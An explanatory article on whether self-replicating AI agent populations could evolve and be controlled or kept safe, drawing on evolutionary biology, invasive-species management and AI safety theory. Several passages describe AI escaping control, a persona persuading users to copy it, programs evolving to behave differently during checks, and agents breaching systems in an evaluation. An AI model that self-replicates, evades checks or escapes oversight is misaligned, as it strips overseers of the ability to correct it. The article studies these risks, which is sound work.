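# Control and safety of self-replicating artificial species

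## What a self-replicating artificial species would be

A self-replicating artificial species would be a population of AI agents that copy themselves, pass their features on to the copies, and multiply at different rates because of those features. An agent here is an AI model, usually a large language model, plus the software that lets it act on a computer and the memory it keeps between tasks. Biologists call something a replicator if it leaves copies of itself and its features affect how many it leaves. Genes and viruses are examples. Evolutionary biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how soon AI agents might become replicators, and whether people could then control the population or at least make it safe.

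The theory starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could build another machine like itself. As *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) summarises his answer, the machine uses a description of itself twice. It first follows the description as instructions for building the offspring, then copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it, so that the offspring can do the same. Living cells use DNA in both ways. Hintze, an artificial life researcher, built a version out of language models. Its genome is a 1,791-byte program that builds and trains a small language model, which learns to write only the text of that program. Given a fixed prompt, the new model writes out the genome, and the cycle repeats.

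An agent can be a self-replicator even if it depends on somebody else's servers and electricity. Viruses, as Hintze points out, use their host's entire machinery for reproduction, and humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies cannot produce.

### The conditions for natural selection

Evolution by natural selection requires variation (members of the population differ), inheritance (copies resemble their parents in the traits that vary) and differences in reproduction (some variants leave more copies because of their inherited traits). When all three are present, natural selection changes the make-up of the population from one generation to the next.

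A variant's fitness is the average number of successors each of its members leaves in its actual environment. If copies are faithful, a variant's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the whole population. For example, suppose a hypothetical variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 1.2 successors per agent in each generation, while every other agent leaves exactly one. Its share will be about 28% after 20 generations and about 94% after 40, even if nobody chose that outcome or noticed the trait that caused it.

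*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) distinguishes an agent's fitness, which is the number of successors it has, from the assigned score that engineers often call "fitness". A training reward or benchmark result may influence which agents people copy, but an agent with excellent scores has a fitness of zero if nobody ever runs it again.

Several parts of an AI agent can carry heritable traits, which are features that pass from an agent to its copies. The weights are the numbers, often billions, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. An adapter is a much smaller file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original file. The code around the model determines which tools it can use. Prompts are standing instructions in plain language, and memory is whatever the agent has written down for later, such as notes, logs and unfinished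 work. Cadotte counts weights, code, instructions and stored working state among the things a successor can inherit. Competition could lead some agents to reproduce more than others. Agents need computing capacity, credentials and places to run, and an inherited trait that helps an agent secure them may leave it with more descendants.

Hintze tested inheritance directly, using models that are tiny by current standards. In each of three successive generations, one model produced 20 offspring genomes, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The others contained errors, all of them fatal, because almost any change breaks such a short program. Hintze then padded the genome with comments, which the computer copies but never runs. One offspring with a garbled word in a comment survived. All 20 of its offspring carried the same garbled word, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. A garbled comment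 doesn't affect reproduction, but in further experiments with small models, Hintze found that selection improved the replicators.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that commercial AI models already qualify as a self-replicating artificial species because people can copy them, their versions differ, and developers reuse the versions that perform well. The argument is fair as far as it goes, but people do the copying. Hintze compares such models to bus timetables, which engineers often improve by generating variants and selecting among them, but which cannot copy themselves. A self-replicating species would need both selection and members that reproduce on their own.

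### What counts as a copy

With animals it is usually obvious what an offspring is. With an agent it depends on which parts have to carry over. Hintze compares five ways in which a language model could reproduce:

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | Replicates but cannot evolve |
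| It writes out a genome that trains a new model | The genome | Errors in writing it out | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| It copies and alters its own weights | The weights | Mutations made by a program that the weights produce | Breaks down, freezes, or adapts a little and stalls |
| It teaches a new model from its own output | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in the output | Genome passes almost intact, knowledge only in part |
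| It copies its weights and trains the copy further on an inherited set of texts | The weights and the texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

Copying the weight file is the easy way for a model to reproduce. Hintze concludes that a model which reproduces this way does not evolve, because perfect copies leave no variation for selection to act on. This is true of the weights, but suppose an agent copies its weights exactly and each copy then keeps its own notes or edits its own instructions. The lineage (the agent and all its descendants) now varies, and the notes and instructions can evolve while the weights stay the same. Cases like this are a good reason for regulators to examine the whole agentic system around a model for the capacity to evolve, as Rana and Singh (2026) recommend in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

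Some agents could reproduce without copying any model weights. *personality self replicators*, an essay about agents like those run on the open-source framework OpenClaw, notes that a small set of text files defines such an agent, while a language model supplies the thinking. The agent only needs to copy the files, but it depends more heavily on outside resources than an agent that copies its own weights.

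A character can also move into different weights. In *persona self replication experiment*, researchers gave a persona, a stable character that a model adopts in conversation, the help of a stronger model and access to tools for further training. The persona, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, directed its own transfer onto a fresh GPT-4o and, somewhat less faithfully, onto Llama-70B, a model with a different architecture. Natural selection can operate whether or not the Llama version is "the same" agent, as long as successors inherit the traits that affect further copying.

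### How digital inheritance differs from biological

Organisms never copy themselves perfectly. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection lowers the mutation rate until chance and the resources that accurate copying takes stop it from falling further. Hintze notes that a language model has no such lower limit, because it can copy files without errors. Whatever it copies that way stops adapting.

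Where digital agents do vary, the changes need not be random. An agent that can write software can edit its own code with a purpose, and it can hand down what it has learned. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model of a population whose environment has just changed:

- In Darwinian evolution individuals keep the behaviour they inherit. The population adapts only as the individuals that already behave well multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if there are few of them at the start.
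- In Lamarckian evolution, which takes its name from the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals also learn during their lives and pass the improvement on.
- In agent-directed evolution they go further, generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

If learning works well enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. These results are theorems about individuals that choose between two actions. The theorems show which mechanisms are faster, but not how many months or years adaptation would take.

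In a small experimental example of acquired traits passing down, the AI company Anthropic tested instances of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, that read notes left by earlier instances. The success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Learning passed down in notes can produce a gain like this without selection, because no variant has to out-reproduce another.

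Agents can also take components from unrelated lineages. An AI system can work out what function it lacks, find suitable code and incorporate it, which Open Forum compares to a bacterium picking up a gene for antibiotic resistance from a quite different kind of bacterium. Animal lineages, by contrast, generally have to wait for the right mutation to gain a new ability.

"Species" is a loose term for self-replicating agents. The textbook definition, a group whose members can interbreed, does not fit agents that do not mate, nor does it fit bacteria, which biologists classify by descent and resemblance. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* uses the term without defining it. A workable definition is a set of lineages that share an ancestor and most of their heritable traits, and that live off the same resources. Two groups of agents with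 identical weights but very different instructions might count as one species or two, but the answer makes little difference to the debate over control.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry built their 2026 paper on evolvable AI around this point. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria and decide which systems get copied, much as farmers do with cattle. In their ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that spread best become common. The philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Feral systems are those that once reproduced under human direction and now reproduce without it.

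The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is an example of breeding. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one as a parent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on benchmarks that include fixing software bugs. Results on those benchmarks largely determine which agents produce further versions. Because the agents' task is programming, a better agent is also better at modifying agents. This is one reason Müller and colleagues see the machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the benchmarks and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. Boudry's view fits the definitions better, because people still set the criterion for success even though the system writes its own variations.

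Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, is the standard example of an ecosystem of self-copying programs. The programs were small and competed for space and processing time in a stretch of computer memory, and they never left this sandbox. Tierra was an ecosystem only in the sense that no person scored the programs or selected which ones survived. Parasites that Ray had not written soon appeared, and they reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Boudry also lists hyper-parasites, deception and arms races among the things that evolved there. These programs were very simple and contained no language model, so exploitation can evolve without intelligence.

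The two scenarios can overlap. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random 32-byte programs, none designed to copy itself, and let them mutate and interact in pairs. Programs that evaluated a polynomial correctly got more chances to interact. The programs evolved to copy themselves as well as to do the arithmetic. When running was penalized, programs became more likely to evolve a conditional stop that halted them early during the experimenter's check but not when they had an opportunity to copy. Richards set the task, as a breeder would, but did not design how the programs met it.

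Freely downloadable models are harder to classify. Müller and colleagues think that copying by thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that these people still count as breeders, even in the thousands, and that most dog breeds and crop varieties came about in the same way.

### Whether any such population exists

As of November 2026, nobody has reported a self-sustaining, evolving population of AI agents outside a laboratory. Even Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), the biologists who warned of the danger, agree. Responding to criticism in *Reply to Boudry*, they write that the self-copying that AI systems have shown so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it opens the way to an ecosystem. Cadotte, writing in November, says proof would require showing that inherited differences affect which lineages leave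 descendants in a deployed population.

A recent warning concerns an earlier step, the replication of small models on household devices. Anthropic said in October that this might be months away, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the company's tests had not shown a small model replicating independently.

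The year's alarming incidents also don't show that such a species exists. In July OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI was running those agents in an evaluation. In November outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, and the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that "superintelligence" was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

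The lack of reports doesn't prove that self-replication hasn't happened. Hintze argues that a large model could hardly spread in secret, because storing and running it takes so much computing power. That argument is much less reassuring for agents that consist of a few text files and use a model running elsewhere than for agents that carry their weights with them. The closest thing to replication in the wild may be a simpler strategy that the GPT-4o persona used earlier, which *persona self replication experiment* also describes. The persona persuaded users to pass on "seed prompts", short texts that would call up the same character in somebody else's conversation, so it still needed people to do the copying.

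## Controlling a population and making it safe are different aims

With a population of self-copying agents, it helps to treat control and safety as separate goals, because people can have either one without the other. Writers on AI often treat them as one. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) collected dozens of definitions of the AI control problem. Some require AI systems to stay strictly under human control, while others require only that they do people no harm. Yampolskiy joins the two goals by asking how humanity can "remain safely in control" while it benefits from a superior intelligence.

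Population control is the ability to set, limit and reverse the size, location and inherited traits of a population. Population safety means that the population never pushes human interests below a stated minimum, no matter who directs it.

### The parts of population control

Somebody with full control over a population of agents can limit how many there are, limit where they run, decide which traits the copies inherit, and shrink the population after it has grown. It is possible to have some of these abilities without the others. A company might cap its coding agents at 1,000 and keep them all on its own servers, but let each copy inherit whatever notes its parent wrote. The agents' behaviour would then drift even though their number stayed the same.

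Cadotte describes how an animal's body regulates when its cells divide and separately sets apart the few cells that can contribute to offspring. A tumour that escapes the limits on cell division can kill the animal, but its mutations normally die with it. Cadotte recommends that AI developers check both how many copies a lineage can make and which of its traits those copies can pass on.

The ability to reverse growth is easy to overlook because a population that nobody has tried to shrink looks the same whether or not anyone could shrink it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people might lose this ability even if no agent resists them. Companies first give AI systems emails and paperwork, then whole departments and supply chains, while employees lose the skills they would need to take over again. The off switch still works, but using it would cut off people's livelihoods,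 and people who can't accept that loss have only nominal control.

### Eradication, containment and suppression

People who manage invasive species have several names for their aims, and the names apply fairly well to AI agents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2014) legally defines three aims, though it calls suppression "population control", using the term in a much narrower sense than the one above.

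| Aim | For an invasive species | For AI agents | When the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradication | Remove the whole population permanently | Delete every copy, including stored ones | When the last copy is gone |
| Containment | Put up barriers against spread beyond the invaded area | Keep the agents off new machines | Not while the population survives |
| Suppression | Keep numbers and harm as low as possible where eradication is out of reach | Keep deleting copies as they appear | Not while the population survives |

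Eradication is harder than it looks, because a population can regrow after every visible member is destroyed. NAISMA's *Setting Invasive Species Management Goals*, from the North American association of invasive species managers, gives the example of musk thistle, whose seeds survive in the soil for 50 years. A landowner who destroys every standing plant still has the seeds. A stored copy of an agent's files can similarly sit on a disk for years and then restart the population. Whether a population has been eradicated also depends on the scale considered. Removing every agent from one cloud provider would eradicate the population there, but if copies run elsewhere, it only suppresses the population as a whole.

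The realistic aim depends on timing. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, describes an "invasion curve" on which eradication becomes less likely to succeed and more expensive as a species spreads. None of the three aims addresses which traits the survivors inherit. This matters more for agents than for thistles because an agent can rewrite its instructions between copies.

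The European Union also distinguishes alien species, which people have introduced outside their natural range, from invasive alien species, whose introduction or spread threatens biodiversity. It puts a species on its main list of invasive species only if the species can establish itself and spread, and is also likely to do significant harm.

### A formal test of safety

To say whether a population is safe, somebody first has to choose what to protect. Cadotte represents this choice by V, a measure of human interests such as survival, autonomy or flourishing. V(p, E) is the value of that measure when the population is in state p (how many agents there are, and of which kinds) and the environment is in state E (the conditions around them, such as the computers they can reach). Vₘᵢₙ is the lowest acceptable value. The safe region is then

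S(E) = {p : V(p, E) ≥ Vₘᵢₙ}

or in words, every population state that keeps V at or above the minimum in environment E.

A population can be inside the safe region today and on its way out. Cadotte therefore requires that

if p₀ is in S(E₀), then pₜ is in S(Eₜ) for every generation t

where p₀ and E₀ are the population and environment at the start, and pₜ and Eₜ are the same things t generations later. This must hold along every path that the model permits, including improbable ones. Mathematicians call such a region invariant, which means that no permitted path starting inside it ever leaves.

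Cadotte illustrates invariance with a system of four states, numbered 0 to 3. From 0 the system can stay put or move to 1, from 1 it can stay or move to 2, and from 2 it can stay or return to 0. State 3 leads only to itself. Suppose V is below the minimum only in state 3. A population that starts in state 0 is then safe, because no permitted step leads from states 0, 1 or 2 to state 3. If a step from 2 to 3 is also permitted, the population is no longer safe, even though it would take at least three steps to reach state 3.

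The test is only as good as the choice of V and the list of permitted paths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people stay rich in absolute terms but lose their influence over the economy. The test would classify that future as safe if V measured only income, but might not if V measured influence. Cadotte allows V to cover several quantities, so that a gain in one need not offset a loss in another. Somebody still has to decide what V includes and where to set the minimum, and people will disagree about both.

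### The four combinations

Maize is a controlled and safe population. Its wild ancestor, a Mexican grass called teosinte, drops its kernels, and animals eat them and spread them in their droppings. Farmers started to collect teosinte seeds about 9,000 years ago. Hake and Ross-Ibarra (2015) explain in *Genetic, evolutionary and plant breeding insights from the domestication of maize* that the kernels of the crop they bred from it stay tight on the cob, so maize needs people to sow it. Control is still incomplete, since maize releases its pollen into the wind, and some of its diversity comes from crosses with teosinte. According to *Seed Shattering*, repeated breeding with weedy and wild relatives may have brought back genes for dropping seed in other crops, and these genes help a crop turn feral.

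Teosinte itself is safe but uncontrolled. Nobody decides how many wild plants grow in Mexico, or where, and they do people little harm.

A population can also be controlled but unsafe. Cadotte gives a mathematical case in which no unauthorised copy ever exists, yet V falls by a fixed amount in each generation. In a made-up example, if V starts at 100, the minimum is 60, and V falls by 2 per generation, it reaches the minimum after 20 generations and drops below it in the 21st.

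Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Businesses mostly serve people because people have money to spend, and people have money mainly because they work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems did the work instead, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and AI systems might then outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. This could happen even if every agent were licensed and counted. People would keep control only as long as they could still shrink the population, even if they chose not to, perhaps because each company feared its competitors. Once shrinking it would do more harm than anyone could bear, they would have lost control as well.

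*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the forecast and a similar scenario, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But a controlled population can be unsafe simply because its owner wants to hurt people. A dictator who could set the number, location and instructions of a million agents would have excellent population control, and any improvement in that control would make matters worse for everyone else.

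Antibiotic-resistant bacteria are neither controlled nor safe. An antibiotic can kill the susceptible bacteria while resistant strains survive and cause later infections, and Cadotte uses this as a warning for AI safeguards. The drug shrinks the population but leaves a larger share of it with inherited resistance, so improving one part of control can worsen another.

Proof that the controls work is therefore not yet proof of safety. To get from one to the other, Cadotte requires independent evidence, about people and not about copying, that every state the controls permit lies within the safe region. For harm that builds up gradually, this becomes a budget. Let m be the margin between V at the start and the minimum. Let κ (kappa) be the most that V can fall per generation for each unauthorised agent, and let N be the total number of unauthorised agents, counting each one again in every generation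 it survives. Let G be all other losses, including those that authorised agents cause. V never falls below the minimum if

κN + G ≤ m

In the made-up illustration, m is 40 and N is zero, but G grows by 2 each generation and uses up the margin in 20 generations. Stricter enforcement against unauthorised copies can reduce only κN, which is already zero.

### Who receives the order

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

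- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes the passenger could do with a workout.

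With each step down the list, the car uses more of its own judgement and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy, who argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, objects to both ends of the list. He argues that people in charge may give foolish or malicious orders, while an AI in charge leaves people with no say, so "neither option provides control and safety". The examples of the dictator and the harmless wild grass show that control and safety are at least separate questions. Maize shows that people can have both with some populations, but maize isn't more intelligent than the farmer.

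Yampolskiy's car example also involves only one AI, which he treats as a simplifying assumption, and he expects several to be harder to make safe. Suppose somebody orders a population of agents to stop copying themselves. Under explicit control, the agents that receive the order and obey it stop immediately, but any that missed it carry on, and all later generations descend from those. Under implicit control, each agent decides when it can safely stop. If 1,000 agents each make one last copy because they judge it harmless, the population doubles. Aligned control requires the agents to work out what people want, and thousands of users may want different things. Yampolskiy remarks that if a random user can control an AI, you aren't the one controlling it. Under delegated control, the agents would decide how many of them there should be. They might do this well, but people would no longer control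 the population.

Explicit control makes the most sense for copying, provided that people apply it to whatever agents need to reproduce. A cloud provider can refuse to start new instances, and a credential service can stop issuing credentials. Neither measure depends on an agent receiving the order or interpreting it correctly. Cadotte similarly suggests that developers specify before deployment who may copy a model, what a successor inherits and which resources it can acquire. Such a rule stops only the agents that have no other way to reproduce. Implicit and aligned control suit the work each agent does for its user, where literal obedience would often be a nuisance.

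### Whether safety without control is only luck

One can object that an uncontrolled population that has done no harm so far has only been lucky. A single mutation or a change in the environment could make it harmful, and nobody could intervene, so calling it safe would be a mistake.

This complaint is fair when a population has nothing but a clean record, but some systems stay within limits because of how they work. In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) classify the states of a system, such as the climate and the economy together, by how much management they need. In a "shelter", the system stays in the desirable region forever without management. From some other states, people have to manage the system to keep it desirable, either until it reaches a shelter or indefinitely. From a "trench",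 no management can ever return it to the desirable region.

A population in a shelter is safe without control, and its safety depends little on luck. Control is not always more dependable. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the same branch of mathematics, viability theory, to a lake polluted by farms. From some starting points, even the most severe control fails, and either the lake becomes overloaded with nutrients or the farming becomes unsustainable. If a system needs permanent management to stay safe, its safety depends on people continuing to manage it, and they may get tired, distracted or outvoted.

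Teosinte has an ecological limit of this kind. It flowers only when days are short, according to Hake and Ross-Ibarra, so the long summer days of higher latitudes hinder its spread without anybody enforcing a boundary. But the limit is a heritable trait, and breeders had to remove it to grow maize further north. A limit that depends on a trait is only as stable as the trait, so Cadotte's test has to cover every inherited change that can occur. For agents that can edit their own code, a limit in their surroundings, such as the electricity supply, looks sturdier than one in their instructions.

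Institutions can also provide limits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody controls the coffee trade as a whole, yet farmers, shippers and baristas acting mostly out of self-interest reliably get coffee to customers. Courts, taxes and markets might restrain AI agents in the same way, without anyone fixing the number of agents. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last. They think institutions have served people reasonably well only because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and buy things, and AI could remove that need. Institutional limits provide safety without control only if they still work as the population of agents grows. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to keep restraining AI agents on its citizens' behalf.

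## The view that aligned systems bred by people stay safe when copied

The most hopeful view of self-copying agents is that people can keep them safe with existing methods. Developers train a model to act as they and its users intend (individual-model alignment) and test it before release. If copies behave like the original, a population that starts with a well-aligned agent will stay aligned. People can deal with any drift in behavior as breeders do, by choosing which versions to copy.

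### Exact copies of a tested model

When a cell copies its DNA, it gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong. Proofreading and repair remove most of these errors. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite a final rate of at most one in ten billion for cells like those of animals and plants. Computers can do better because they can check the result. A developer can calculate a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of a file, for both the original and the copy. If the codes match, the files are almost certainly identical. If they differ, the developer deletes the copy and makes another.

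Exact copying also lets a developer apply one model's test results to all its copies, because a copy run with the same software and settings gives the same answers with the same probabilities. A farmer has to judge each new calf separately, since a calf with two gentle parents may still turn out aggressive.

This argument applies only to the parts of a system that stay identical. Researchers need experiments to find out whether alignment survives changes to an agent's notes or instructions. Copying also preserves any fault the tests missed.

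### Why an agent would give its successors the same goals

An agent that can write software might build an improved successor instead of an exact copy, and a hash can't show that such a successor is safe. But an agent with good goals has a reason to pass them on. For example, an agent whose goal is to cure malaria might have to choose between building two equally capable successors, one that would also work on malaria and one that would trade shares. The first is clearly better by the agent's current goal, which is the one it uses to choose. For the same reason, the agent would not want to rewrite its own goal. An agent with bad goals has just as much reason to preserve them, so developers would have to give the first agent good goals.

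An agent may have a reason to build a faithful successor without knowing how to recognise one. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent could prove that a successor was safe to build. They called agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves "tiling" agents, because the pattern repeats in each generation like tiles on a floor.

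Suppose such an agent reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only after it has proved in T that the action achieves its goal, G. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because a clever successor is useful for finding actions that its builder didn't think of. The agent therefore needs a general argument:

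1. The successor takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves G.
2. Anything that T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action that the successor takes achieves G.

The trouble is in step 2. Let φ be a statement such as "this action achieves G", and write □φ for "T proves φ". Step 2 requires T to prove □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true) for every statement of this kind. But according to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955,

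if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

So the agent can trust the successor's proof that an action achieves G only if T already proves this without relying on that trust. If T could prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, it would prove every statement, including false ones such as 1 = 0.

An agent can avoid the problem by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor does. If T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, an agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. But each generation then has to reason in a weaker system than its parent, so a lineage that starts with T₁₀ reaches T₀ after ten generations and can't approve another successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods of avoiding the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

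Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successor, but it does not make the successor more dangerous. An exact copy of a safe agent is as safe as the original in the same conditions, even if neither can prove it. Language models also act without formal proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) therefore studies agents that weigh probabilities, for which Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. In its simplest result, an agent plans in advance what to do in every possible situation. If the agent's reward depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it never does better by rewriting itself, because it could have planned the same behavior from the start.

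Real agents can't plan for everything in advance, and agents that make one decision at a time can fail to coordinate with themselves. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to press a red or a green button. Somebody then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it should press red too, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent might want to rewrite itself.

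Demski and colleagues first assume that one-at-a-time agents avoid such traps, and use this to prove that the agents don't want to rewrite themselves. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to try narrower ones. They also say that theorems of this kind are still far from offering much practical advice. An agent with stable goals has a good reason to pass them on, but nobody has shown that a realistic agent would reliably succeed.

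### Groups of identical copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that copies with the same goals could also keep one another from drifting away from those goals. He was writing about emulations, hypothetical software models of human brains accurate enough to do almost any mental work. In a seminar talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent programs more generally.

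A company could save the state of an emulation when it is alert and loyal, then examine copies of that state through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. If the company liked the results, it would start working copies from the same state. It would delete each copy after a short time, before experience could change the copy's values, and start a fresh one. Most people would object to being deleted at the end of a shift, but Shulman describes groups of copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, because its members act much like social insects that die for the colony.

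These resets erase whatever a copy has learned or come to want, so later copies don't inherit it and selection can't build on differences between copies. But the group also loses everything useful its members learned. If the company saves a new state to keep that knowledge, it needs to test that state too.

Shulman thinks a superorganism could limit its own numbers. When an ordinary lineage becomes more productive, making more copies is profitable until competition between them drives their wages down to the cost of the hardware. A superorganism could stop earlier and keep its wages high without patents or courts to prevent unlicensed copying. Two countries that distrust each other could also form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. If either side broke an agreement, the other side's inspectors could raise the alarm.

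All this would greatly help whoever chose the saved state. Shulman points out that the same copies could enforce a democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. A superorganism might also start a war that would destroy 90% of its own members, because it could replace them afterwards. Before effective controls existed, competition might push such groups to adopt changes that made them more productive but risked altering their values. Shulman therefore recommends that people select and test the first emulations carefully. Copy groups could make a population much easier to control, but they would make it safe only if the original had the right values.

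Developers already do something similar when they start many short-lived instances of a language model from the same weights. The comparison is weaker if instances leave notes for later ones, because a fresh start no longer removes everything earlier instances picked up.

### Domestication as a source of docility

Boudry and Friederich were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI. They accept that AI development can meet the three conditions for natural selection, but they think that very little about what will evolve can be predicted from those conditions, and that the outcome depends mainly on who controls reproduction. Their case doesn't require copies or successors to be perfect.

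Breeders have selected many dog breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so the dogs that leave the most descendants are often the least selfish. House cats are less domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI models are more like dogs, because people decide which ones to build and release. OpenAI's staff made those decisions for GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

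Boudry and Friederich expect several groups to select for docility. Companies want products they can sell, users want assistants that follow instructions, and regulators can punish companies whose systems cause harm. A model that ignores its users will probably have few successors. Suppose half the versions of a model are docile, and people copy each docile version twice as often as each of the others. If the copies are faithful, the docile share rises to about 97% after five generations. A harmful variant could take over in the same way if it had the copying advantage instead.

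Competition between companies need not make these systems unsafe. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case about nuclear power. They admit that reactors are easier to regulate than AI, because the main ways reactors fail are well understood, while people use AI for almost everything. But they argue that an AI system with many uses will also face many kinds of tests, none of which favours systems that seek dominance.

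The argument also holds when many people do the selecting. If thousands of users choose models for their own purposes, a model still spreads because it suits somebody, whereas blind selection favours whatever spreads best. Boudry adds that users want different things, so it is less likely that all lineages will develop the same dangerous trait. Dog breeders, for example, produced both poodles and guard dogs.

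Boudry and Friederich argue that domesticated AI will probably not develop the instinctive selfishness of wild animals, but they say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction. Their argument is also hard to combine with the argument that aligned systems would pass good goals on to their successors. An agent protects its goals across generations only if it has stable goals. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry denies that today's systems have such goals, so he could hardly count on them to pass good ones on.

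### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that human breeders will stay in control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's control over their reproduction. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control.

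Dogs are a counterexample to the part about animals, since breeders selected them for obedience, which made them easier to control. But AI developers want obedience and intelligence at the same time, and greater intelligence may make obedience harder to enforce. Domestication can also make animals and plants less able to live in the wild, although *Getting Back to Nature* notes that many feral populations have survived there. By contrast, developers who train agents to write software, run servers and work for long periods without help are giving them skills that would help them survive without people.

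Boudry answers that chess computers, after decades of improvement, now play far better than any human but have not become harder to control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he adds that it is far from settled how closely thinking and motivation go together. The chess example shows that a system can get much better at a task without acquiring a wish to dominate anyone. It is weaker evidence that people could stop a highly capable system that was doing harm for another reason, such as a badly specified task, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent with access to computers can do far more.

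Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. A population that reproduced once an hour would go through 8,760 generations in a year. The more important protection is that blind selection would first have to start.

### Tests that see only behaviour

Breeders judge a dog by how it looks and behaves, which biologists call its phenotype. In a reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems in the same way, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. This is a serious problem for the argument from exact copying. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears at random in one task out of a million. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing it. If the developer then runs a million copies that each do ten tasks a day, the fault will appear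 about ten times a day.

Boudry grants that people will probably have to rely on such tests and that this is "not without risk", but he replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Breeding sometimes failed, though, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. A bad potato variety spreads only as fast as farmers can plant it, which gives people time to notice. Domestication without understanding can work well when failures are small and visible, but Müller and colleagues doubt that AI failures would be.

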